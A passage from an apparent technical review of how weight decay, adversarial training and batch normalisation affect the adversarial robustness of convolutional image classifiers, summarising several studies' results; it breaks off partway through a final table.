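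Liang and Huang compared weight decay with two methods that act on the norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch its input. Singular value clipping caps the L2 norm. Norm decay, which they introduced, penalises either the L1 or the L∞ norm. They trained 17 versions of every network: one without regularisation, and four at different strengths for each method, counting the two forms of norm decay separately. Each version trained for 120 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01.

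Every version had practically zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255 and at 4/255, so none of these penalties gave useful protection against attacks of ordinary size. Liang and Huang had to reduce the budget to 1/255, a single step in the brightness of an 8-bit image, to see any effect. The results for weight decay below give clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

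| Network | No weight decay | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 90.2 / 60.3 | 90.1 / 60.6 | 91.7 / 60.5 | 91.6 / 56.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 92.7 / 40.9 | 93.1 / 33.9 | 94.1 / 33.7 | 94.3 / 28.2 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 92.4 / 34.8 | 93.0 / 37.0 | 93.9 / 32.8 | 94.2 / 23.5 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 / 34.8 | 91.3 / 31.0 | 92.3 / 30.0 | 94.4 / 30.3 | 93.6 / 23.7 |

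The strongest weight decay lowered robust accuracy in all four networks while raising clean accuracy. In ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 8.8 points and clean accuracy rose by 1.1. Strong weight decay tends to have the opposite effect on a linear classifier, lowering clean accuracy while increasing the distance between the data and the boundary.

Weaker settings gave mixed results. In VGG-11, robust accuracy stayed within half a point of the unregularised network for every λ up to 10⁻³, and at 10⁻³ clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points. ResNet-18 gained 3.9 points of robust accuracy at λ = 10⁻⁵, and SENet-18 gained 1.3 at 10⁻⁴. RegNetX-200MF lost robustness at every setting.

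Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With the usual batch size of 128, a λ of 10⁻⁵ acting alone would shrink the weights by only about 3% over all of training, so it should change very little. Yet ResNet-18 gained 3.9 points at this setting and RegNetX-200MF lost 3.8. If training runs can differ by about 4 points for reasons unrelated to weight decay, the small gains are not convincing. The losses at 10⁻² are easier to believe because they occurred in all four networks and exceeded 8 points in three of them.

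VGG-11, the shallowest network judging by its name, lost the least at λ = 10⁻² (3.9 points, against 8.8 to 12.2 for the others). This would fit weight decay doing worse in deeper networks, but VGG-11 is also the only one without shortcuts and was far more robust than the others to begin with.

Penalising layer norms directly didn't consistently help either. At its strongest setting, L∞ norm decay reduced ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 20.0%, while L1 norm decay of 10⁻³ raised VGG-11's from 60.2% to 62.5%. Clipping the singular values of ResNet-18 at 1.5 gave the best result, increasing robust accuracy to 43.2% and clean accuracy to 94.2%. The same setting lowered VGG-11's robust accuracy by 6.1 points, so clipping doesn't reliably help even for networks of similar size on one dataset.

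Stricter constraints can do a little better at ordinary perturbation sizes. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on the best published CIFAR-10 model built with BCOP, a method that forces each convolutional layer to be orthogonal so that it can't stretch its input. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with practically zero for the networks above and 59.5% for the best defences at the time. Clean accuracy was only 72.2%. BCOP also changes how the network computes its output, so Liang and Huang couldn't tell whether the smaller norms or the new design caused the improvement. They raised a similar concern about Parseval networks, an earlier method that keeps layers close to orthogonal, because its published results show slight improvements in most cases and lower robustness in some.

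Liang and Huang suggest that restricting the weights makes it harder for the network to stay flat near the data while classifying well. They support this with proofs about layer norms and sensitivity, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation.

### A finer sweep with black-box attacks

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 18 values of λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², kept the learning rate at 0.1, and averaged each result over three runs. They used two black-box attacks, which don't need access to the network's weights, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per image. The transfer attack tested the target on adversarial examples made on ten other networks.

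A selection of their results for single networks:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, query attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 27% | 16% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 88% | 25% | 18% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 94% | 32% | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ (default) | 95% | 28% | 0% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 93% | 33% | 0% |
| 10⁻² | 79% | 16% | 11% |

In Zimmer and Karame's experiments on single networks, robust accuracy varied between 23% and 34%, without a clear trend, for λ up to 4 × 10⁻³, and then fell to 16%. These results don't support their conclusion that raising λ improves robustness to query attacks.

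The claim fits better for groups of networks that each train on a separate part of the data and average their logits. With seven such networks and an even split of the data, accuracy under the query attack rose from 34% at λ = 10⁻⁶ to 48% at λ = 10⁻³, but clean accuracy also rose, from 74% to 88%. At least part of the gain may therefore come from the larger λ making networks with too little data better classifiers in general.

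Under the transfer attack, weight decay appears harmful. Robust accuracy reached 41% at λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ but was between 0% and 1% for all settings from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻³. Transferred examples work best when the target resembles the networks that produced them, and those ten networks had the default weight decay, so the higher accuracy with weak decay doesn't mean that the input margins were larger. Zimmer and Karame's similar explanation is that a less smooth target has gradients that align less with those of the attacker's networks, so it resists transferred examples but remains easier to attack directly.

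The query results also overstate robustness. Liang and Huang found practically no robust accuracy for ResNet-18 at the same budget, whatever the weight decay. The 23% to 34% robust accuracy here mostly reflects how little Square Attack can do with 500 queries. A difference between two settings could just mean that one network takes more queries to attack.

### Twenty-eight layers and a longer attack

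The effect of attack strength is clearest in a 28-layer WideResNet. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained this network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and again with excessive weight decay that increased during training. They attacked both versions with PGD at the standard L2 budget of 0.5.

After 5 steps of PGD, the version with weight decay had a robust accuracy of 7.11%, against 0.12% for the version without it. After 100 steps, the robust accuracy of the version with weight decay was below 0.1%. The apparent benefit at 5 steps arose because PGD needed more steps to find adversarial examples that already existed.

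Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the delay to training conditions under which a linear approximation of the loss guides the attack less well. They tested this by starting PGD in a direction along which the gradient changes rapidly. With the same total computation as the 5-step attack, this reduced robust accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and another method that uses curvature reduced it to 3.60%. Heavy weight decay had apparently made this network harder to attack with a few gradient steps, but not more robust.

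A weak attack can also hide a benefit of weight decay. Without weight decay, logits tend to be larger, so vanishing gradients are more likely to stop the attack. Lee and Chandrakasan addressed this by targeting the second most likely class whenever the ordinary attack failed. On a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, at an L∞ budget of 4/255, this change lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 points without regularisation and by 4.48 points with weight decay. The ordinary FGSM attack had therefore overstated the robustness of the unregularised network by more. Under PGD, the drops were only 0.87 and 0.19 points.

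### What else changed with depth

None of these experiments varies depth alone. Across them, the benefit of regularisation appears to fade and then reverse as networks get deeper, but several other things also differ between the experiments.

The experiments differ in dataset as well as depth. The positive result for LeNet is on MNIST, while the negative results for deeper networks are on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that many standard architectures are more vulnerable at the start of training when they have more inputs. A unit with d inputs usually starts with weights of about 1/√d in size, so the sizes of its weights add up to about √d. The L1 norm of the loss's input gradient, which determines the first-order effect of an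 L∞ attack, grows at the same rate almost regardless of the architecture. Going from 784 inputs to 3,072 would therefore roughly double it, even if the number of layers stayed the same.

Tanay and Griffin's digits didn't become easier to attack when enlarged, so a trained linear model doesn't inevitably become more vulnerable as image size grows. In networks, however, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still grew with image size after ordinary training. The content of the images also matters. At an attack budget of 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan's unregularised 28-layer network kept 3.69% robust accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, but none on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size.

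The networks also differ in normalisation. Galloway and colleagues' small network had none, whereas ResNets and WideResNets normally use batch normalisation, which can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights in the layer before it. Batch normalisation can also interfere with the measurement of robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan trained their smaller network with and without it, using no explicit regularisation in either case. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, the normalised version looked more robust, at 6.26% against 2.55%. After they corrected the attack for vanishing gradients and for the kinks in the network's function, the order reversed, with 0.07% for the normalised version and 1.67% for the other.

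The deeper networks also differ from the small ones in design, especially in having shortcut connections. All the networks from LeNet onwards are convolutional, so the pattern may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

The attacks were not comparable either. They ranged from gradient ascent on ten images to AutoAttack, with budgets from 1/255 to more than 40/255. Weight decay may have changed the input margins even when every version of a network has zero robust accuracy at a given budget, because that budget is too large to show the change.

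Strong weight decay improved clean accuracy in LeNet and in Liang and Huang's networks, but at λ = 10⁻² it lowered the clean accuracy of Zimmer and Karame's ResNet-18 by about 16 points compared with the default. This makes it hard to separate the effect of smaller weights from the effect of fitting the data more or less closely. Galloway and colleagues noticed that networks which underfit more, for instance from a different optimiser, lost accuracy more gradually as the attack grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness. Training length therefore also matters, and it ranged from 50 epochs for LeNet to 250 for Galloway and colleagues' small network.

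Even the values of λ are hard to compare, because how much each step shrinks the weights depends on the product of λ and the learning rate. LeNet's "high" weight decay of 10⁻¹ was used with a learning rate of 0.0005, and Zimmer and Karame's default of 5 × 10⁻⁴ with an initial learning rate of 0.1. At the start of training, the "high" setting in the small network therefore shrank each weight by the same fraction per step as the default in the deeper one.

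## Weight decay combined with adversarial training

Deep networks that train only on clean images gain little or no robustness from weight decay. When similar networks train on adversarial examples, the choice of λ can change robust accuracy by five points or more. These results are easier to reconcile if we split robust accuracy into two parts:

robust test accuracy = robust training accuracy − robust generalisation gap.

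Robust training accuracy is the share of training images that the network classifies correctly under attack. The gap is how much lower this share is on new images.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, measured both parts for VGG-19, a plain 19-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. After ordinary training, the network classified every clean training image correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0% on both the training and test sets, so the gap was zero. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 99.98% on the training set and 41.1% on the test set, a gap of 58.9 points.

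Weight decay is a method for narrowing the gap between training and test performance, so it can help an adversarially trained network generalise the robustness it learns from adversarial training. But weight decay doesn't create robustness by itself, so if robust training accuracy is zero, there is nothing to generalise.

### Robust overfitting

When a network trains on clean images, extra training rarely harms its test accuracy, so researchers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) report in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a WideResNet for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy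 on the training set kept rising. They call this robust overfitting.

Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. When Rice and colleagues continued to train an existing robust model on the much larger ImageNet dataset, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by only 2.7 points.

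The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when the network did best on held-out images. With 1,000 training images held out, early stopping gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, just below its peak of 53.3% during training.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether an L2 penalty could replace early stopping. They trained the ResNet-18 with values of λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5, mostly in steps of a factor of ten. At the best setting, robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8%, compared with 53.1% for early stopping. (An appendix table gives 48.6% instead of 44.8%, and the paper is also inconsistent about which λ was best.) Combining the penalty with early stopping gave 53.6%, hardly better than early stopping alone. Very large values of λ removed the overfitting, but only because the network could no longer fit the training images.

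The experiment shows that adding more weight decay is a poor substitute for early stopping, but not that weight decay is unimportant in adversarial training, because the smallest λ Rice and colleagues tried was 5 × 10⁻⁴, a common default. They also didn't try anything between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³.

### Small changes in λ

Pang and colleagues tested the weaker weight decay settings. They trained a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training for 110 epochs, and for each weight decay coefficient λ they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

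| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Increasing λ from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ raised robust accuracy by about 7 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A network twice as wide gained 5.7 points under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement, since most of it remains under the stronger attack. By contrast, Lee and Chandrakasan's network, which was trained without adversarial examples, lost its apparent benefit once PGD had enough steps.

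Pang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints, so the gain also doesn't come only from avoiding the late decline. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. When Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate earlier, before overfitting set in, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ still gave the best robustness. They also drew slices through the input space around some images, with one axis along the PGD perturbation and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was wider at the larger λ. The slices agree with the accuracy figures but are too few to establish average input margins.

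This result is compatible with the negative one from Rice and colleagues because they tested λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ upwards, while Pang and colleagues tested lower values. On CIFAR-10, reducing λ below 5 × 10⁻⁴ lowers robust accuracy by several points, and increasing it tenfold or more gains little over early stopping.

Other forms of adversarial training showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. TRADES trains a network to classify unperturbed inputs correctly and penalises it for changing its output when the input is perturbed. Raising its weight decay coefficient λ from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the network's width and on how batch normalisation operated during the attack. FastAT and FreeAT, which use less compute, gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points from the same change. Their gains may have been smaller because they trained for 15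 and 24 epochs, leaving less time for overfitting, or because they generate their training attacks differently.

These differences are large enough that a new defence could appear to beat an older one simply because it was trained with a better λ. Of the 21 published methods whose settings Pang and colleagues list, nine used a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 10⁻⁴. Retraining TRADES with 5 × 10⁻⁴ was enough to overtake the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

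No single value of λ works for every network. Pang and colleagues had to reduce λ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for several alternatives to ReLU, including tanh, because 5 × 10⁻⁴ made their ResNet-18 much worse. They also warn that their findings on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets.

Raising λ in the 34-layer network helps about as much as weight decay did in Galloway and colleagues' four-layer network, where it usually added 3 to 6 points, apparently also with adversarial training. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results give no sign that the benefit disappears with depth.

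### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed λ has to work for the whole of training, even though the gradient of the loss changes a great deal. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) tested 17 fixed values of λ between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻³ on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer WideResNet. The network overfitted with small values and couldn't fit the perturbed training images with large ones. Even the best value, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, left some robust overfitting late in training.

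Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w. Leaving out the learning rate, each step moves the weights by a length of ‖g‖ for the loss and λ‖w‖ for the decay. Under a fixed λ the ratio between these lengths drifts. Adaptive weight decay holds it near a chosen constant c by resetting λ at every iteration:

1. Perturb the current batch of images with PGD and compute g from the loss on the perturbed images.
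2. Set λ = c‖g‖ / ‖w‖.
3. Smooth this value by averaging it with the previous smoothed value, with a weight of 0.9 on the new one and 0.1 on the old.
4. Update the weights with w ← w − η(g + λw), using the smoothed λ.

Ghiasi and colleagues used c = 0.022 in their main CIFAR experiments, so the weight-decay part of each update was about 2.2% as large as the gradient part. If ‖w‖ is 10 and ‖g‖ is 0.5, step 2 gives λ = 0.0011. If ‖g‖ then doubles, λ rises to 0.0022, and if ‖w‖ also halves, λ rises to 0.0044. The extra computation is negligible because training already computes g and the method treats λ as a constant when it updates the weights.

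With a fixed λ, the pull towards zero weakens as the weights shrink. Under the adaptive rule, the pull depends only on the gradient, so it can shrink the weights much further. It is also stronger when the gradient is large. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this helps late in training, when the remaining large gradients tend to come from examples that the network could fit only by memorising them.

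They compared the method with the best fixed λ from a search over about twice as many values. Both versions trained for 200 epochs with 7-step PGD and used early stopping on a held-out tenth of the training images. Robust accuracy below is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Weight norm ‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best fixed λ | 84.3% | 45.2% | 35.6 |
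| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 87.1% | 50.0% | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, best fixed λ | 60.2% | 22.5% | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive | 61.4% | 27.2% | 13.4 |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy also improved. On four other datasets, robust accuracy rose by 0.5 to 6.9 points.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is rather weak, however. Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% with a fixed λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is better than the adaptive result. Their network was slightly deeper, and they didn't set aside a tenth of the training images, but they also trained for 110 epochs instead of 200. Training length matters a lot in this comparison, as further CIFAR-10 runs by Ghiasi and colleagues show:

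| Epochs | Robust accuracy, best fixed λ | Robust accuracy, adaptive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 4.3 |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 4.3 |

With a fixed λ, robust accuracy was highest after the shortest training, and the adaptive method improved that result by only 1.5 points. Much of its larger gain in the longer runs therefore comes from limiting the damage from extra training. On ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues used a schedule that didn't cause overfitting, and the adaptive method performed about as well as a fixed λ. Rice and colleagues found severe overfitting on ImageNet when they continued training well past that stage.

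The gain also depended on the perturbation budget, ε. When Ghiasi and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same ε, adaptive weight decay added 0.5 points at 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255, 4.9 at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255. The gain was smallest at 2/255, where adversarial training is closest to ordinary training.

Depth did not reduce the gain in the few networks tested. On CIFAR-100, the improvement over the best fixed λ was 3.0 points for an 18-layer ResNet, 4.4 for a 50-layer ResNet and 4.6 for the 28-layer WideResNet. These figures compare two ways of applying weight decay, so they don't measure weight decay's total contribution to each network's robustness.

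Smaller weights may not be the reason for the improvement. On SVHN, the adaptive method made the weight norm 19 times smaller and added 2.9 points of robust accuracy. On the Flowers dataset, the norm was only 1.4 times smaller, but the gain was 6.9 points. If small weights were the direct cause, one would expect a larger reduction in the norm to bring a larger gain, although differences between the datasets could hide this relationship.

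Another possibility is that the method stops the network from fitting a few awkward images, as weight decay does in a linear classifier. An experiment on clean images provides some evidence for this. Ghiasi and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with fixed and adaptive weight decay and got a test accuracy of 83.2% both times. The network with adaptive weight decay fitted 95.3% of the training images, against 98.6% with fixed weight decay, and many of the images it left unfitted had wrong or ambiguous labels. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't repeat this check for adversarial training, where it would bear more directly on robustness.

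### The weights of robust networks

Liang and Huang tested whether adversarial training tends to produce small weights, as would be expected if small weights made a network robust. They trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF with three adversarial training methods and computed the L∞ norm of every layer. The norms were comparable to those of ordinarily trained networks or larger. The difference was clearest in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, whose adversarially trained versions had especially large norms and far higher robust accuracy.

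Xiao and colleagues found the same with another measure in VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers. They multiplied together the Frobenius norms of all the layers (each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights), then divided the product by the training-set margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this ratio was larger after adversarial training.

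This doesn't contradict the small norms that adaptive weight decay produced. Ghiasi and colleagues compared only adversarially trained networks, and those with smaller weights were more robust. Liang and Huang, like Xiao and colleagues, compared networks trained with different objectives, and the robust ones had weights at least as large as those of the others. The size of the weights therefore doesn't measure robustness across training methods.

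Xiao and colleagues multiply the layer norms because the product appears in a bound they proved on the robust generalisation gap. For a fully connected network with l layers and maximum width h, which trains on n images of norm at most B, the bound grows in proportion to

(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n,

where M_j is the largest Frobenius norm allowed in layer j. Reducing every M_j by 10% would lower the product by 86% in a 19-layer network, so the theorem gives weight decay a possible way to improve robust generalisation, and one that becomes more powerful with depth. But the bound is far too loose to predict anything. Its value exceeds 10⁹ for the VGG networks, whereas the gap can never be more than 100%.

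Adding weight decay to adversarial training narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy for VGG-16 and VGG-19. When Xiao and colleagues raised λ from 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³, the gap was narrowest between about 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³, but training error rose as λ increased. They had found the best robust accuracy at a smaller λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Above that value, stronger decay seems to reduce robust training accuracy by more than it narrows the gap.

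At λ = 9 × 10⁻³, training and test error both reached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so the gap between them had almost vanished because the network had learned nothing. Xiao and colleagues report that training also failed completely at λ = 10⁻². Even the smallest weight measure they recorded for adversarial training in this range, 6.0 × 10¹² at λ = 4 × 10⁻³, was about three times the value for ordinary training.

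They hypothesise that a network with small weights can't fit adversarial examples, so adversarial training has to produce larger ones, but they say this needs larger experiments. Zimmer and Karame's results offer some support, because their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 still reached 79% clean accuracy with the same λ of 10⁻² and the same initial learning rate of 0.1. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the hypothesis is right, the largest λ a deep network can train with is lower when it has to fit perturbed images, which limits how much weight decay can narrow the robust generalisation gap.

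## The scale of the logits in deep networks

Weight decay can help deep networks when they train on adversarial examples, so something specific to ordinary training seems to prevent the benefit. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the scale of the logits was the cause. In a linear classifier, weight decay shrinks ‖w‖, which rescales the loss so that correctly classified images continue to influence training. If extra layers weakened weight decay's effect on the logits, the benefit would fade with depth, and a better λ or a direct limit on the logits should restore it.

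### Depth and the cost of large logits

Multiplying every weight by a in an L-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation multiplies the logits by a^L, so a 10% cut shrinks them far more with 32 layers than with 4. The boundary stays where it was. (With biases the rule fails, because a bias in a late layer passes through fewer layers than one in an early layer, and the boundary moves.)

The same rule that makes weight decay look more powerful in deeper networks also lets them produce large logits with a smaller increase in the L2 penalty. To multiply its output by ten, a one-layer network has to make its weights ten times larger, which raises the penalty a hundredfold. A ten-layer network only has to enlarge the weights in each layer by 26%, which raises the penalty by 58%.

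A deep linear classifier gives the exact cost. Its layers W₁, …, W_L multiply out to a single weight vector w, and weight decay penalises the sum of their squared norms. The average of several non-negative numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so

(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²) / L ≥ (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖²)^(1/L).

The norm of a product is never more than the product of the norms, so ‖w‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖. Together these give

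‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L · ‖w‖^(2/L).

The two sides are equal when all layers have the same norm and each one passes on a single direction that lines up with the next layer. The smallest sum of squared layer norms that can produce w from L layers is therefore L · ‖w‖^(2/L).

| Layers | Penalty at ‖w‖ = 100 | Penalty at ‖w‖ = 200 | λ needed to hold ‖w‖ at 100, relative to one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
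| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 29 | about 4,000 |

Training settles where increasing ‖w‖ raises the penalty exactly as fast as it lowers the loss, and the last column follows from this condition. Adding layers while keeping λ fixed therefore regularises the logit scale much less, at least while ‖w‖ is well above 1.

However, the penalty still depends only on ‖w‖ at any depth. For a given ‖w‖, the direction with the lowest loss is also the same at any depth. Extra linear layers therefore change the λ that produces a particular boundary, but they don't let weight decay produce any boundary that it couldn't produce with one layer.

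With more than two layers, the penalty rises so steeply near zero that very small values of ‖w‖ are unstable. Suppose every training image lies 1 from the boundary on the correct side, and the loss is softplus. With two layers, ‖w‖ can settle at any positive value, given the right λ. With ten layers, it can't settle below about 1.07, and decay strong enough to push it lower makes all the weights collapse to zero. Weight decay may therefore be unable to produce the nearest centroid classifier, which is the limit for very small ‖w‖.

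Temperature obeys the same exponent. In a bias-free ReLU network, training at temperature τ with weight decay λ has the same optimum, up to a rescaling of the weights, as training at temperature 1 with weight decay

λ · τ^(2/L).

A network with L layers can cancel a temperature of τ by multiplying every layer's weights by τ^(1/L), which multiplies the weight decay penalty by τ^(2/L). A temperature of 50 is therefore equivalent to 2,500 times as much weight decay with one layer, 50 times as much with two, 2.2 times as much with ten and only 1.17 times as much with 50.

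A badly chosen λ probably doesn't fully explain the lack of robustness, because Liang and Huang raised λ by a factor of 1,000 in networks of 11 to 18 layers and got no useful robustness at any setting. But most modern deep networks also contain batch normalisation, which breaks the link between λ and the logits.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation centres each unit's values over the current batch and divides them by their standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β. If the weights feeding the unit double, the values and their standard deviation both double, so the output stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The weights feeding a normalised unit can therefore be scaled to any size without changing what the network computes.

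van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect on such weights. It changes their scale, and through this the effective learning rate. If a layer's output doesn't depend on the length of w, halving w doubles the gradient. The same learning rate then produces a step twice as long on a vector half as long, so the direction of w turns four times as far. In general, the effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖w‖². Adam, which rescales each gradient, removes only part of this dependence, according to van Laarhoven.

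More recent work describes where the weights settle. Since changing the length of w has no effect on the loss, the gradient is at right angles to w, and each step makes w slightly longer. Weight decay shortens it again. AdamW's steps have a roughly constant size u relative to the learning rate, so if they too are at right angles to w, ‖w‖² grows by about η²u² per step and shrinks by about 2ηλ‖w‖². These balance when

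‖w‖ = u · √(η / 2λ).

*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this steady state for networks trained with AdamW. The typical size of a weight settles in proportion to √(η/λ), regardless of its initial value, and each update then acts like a rotation by an angle that grows as √(ηλ). In the paper's experiments on language models, changing η/λ rescaled the singular values of the weight matrices (how much each matrix stretches its input in different directions) but hardly changed their relative sizes. In this steady state, with η fixed, making λ 100 times larger makes the weights ten times smaller and turns them ten times as far with each update.

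*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) argues that large language models have so much training data that overfitting is unlikely, and that weight decay mainly stabilises training. With a constant λ, the weights keep shrinking as the learning rate falls. Apte reduced λ in step with the learning rate, which kept the weights at a roughly constant size and reached the same validation loss in about 30% fewer steps in the largest model. The argument about overfitting doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, but the learning rate's effect on the size of the weights does.

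Weight decay still partly controls the scale of the logits because the final layer usually has no normalisation after it. In a plain stack of layers with batch normalisation everywhere else, shrinking every weight matrix by 10% shrinks the logits by 10%, whether there are 4 layers or 32. If γ and β also shrink by 10%, the logits shrink by 19%, because their scale depends on both the final weight matrix and the last γ and β, but not on those in earlier layers. Scaling the parameters by a therefore multiplies the logits by a or a², rather than by a^L as it would without normalisation.

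If ordinary ResNets behave like this, varying λ mainly changes how fast their early layers learn. That could help explain why stronger weight decay raised clean accuracy in Liang and Huang's networks without making them more robust, although they didn't test this explanation.

### Batch normalisation and vulnerability

Batch normalisation may also reduce robustness directly. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalisation. They then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.03 in rescaled pixel units (roughly 2/255).

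| Layers | Clean / robust accuracy without batch normalisation | Clean / robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3% / 55.6% | 90.5% / 40.6% |
| 11 | 90.4% / 53.7% | 91.2% / 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% / 40.3% | 93.0% / 28.5% |
| 16 | did not train | 92.8% / 28.9% |
| 19 | did not train | 92.7% / 30.0% |

At the three depths where both versions trained, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about 1 point and lowered robust accuracy by 10 to 15 points. The normalised networks had a higher initial learning rate, 0.1 instead of 0.01. But the learning rate can't be the whole cause, because batch normalisation also lowered an 8-layer network's robust accuracy by 17 points in a separate comparison with both learning rates at 0.01.

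These results come closest so far to a controlled test of depth. Without batch normalisation, robust accuracy fell by 15 points between 8 and 13 layers, so normalisation is not the only reason the deeper networks were less robust. With batch normalisation, robust accuracy hardly changed between 13 and 19 layers. By contrast, Galloway and colleagues found that robustness rose with depth in fully connected networks on MNIST without batch normalisation. They didn't vary weight decay in either experiment, so neither tests whether its benefit fades with depth.

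Normalisation also reduced robustness in other tests. On SVHN, it lowered an 8-layer VGG network's accuracy under the L∞ attack from 27% to 10%. In pre-trained ImageNet networks of 11 to 19 layers, it lowered top-five accuracy on attacked images by 9 to 11 points. A 28-layer WideResNet with all but one of its normalisation layers removed had 20.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.9% for the standard version. Galloway and colleagues say that they did not intend these tests as a formal security evaluation. However, doubling the number of PGD steps on the 16-layer network lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, and Lee and Chandrakasan, using corrected attacks, also found that normalisation made a network less robust.

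They attribute this to normalisation discarding information about distances. It gives every unit the same mean and variance in each batch, so a network can't easily tell clear examples, which should have a wide margin, from ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof that stacking many normalised layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. The robustness measurements don't test either mechanism directly.

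Galloway and colleagues varied weight decay in a small network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The normalised version had batch normalisation on one hidden layer. They measured robust accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.2% | 53.2% |
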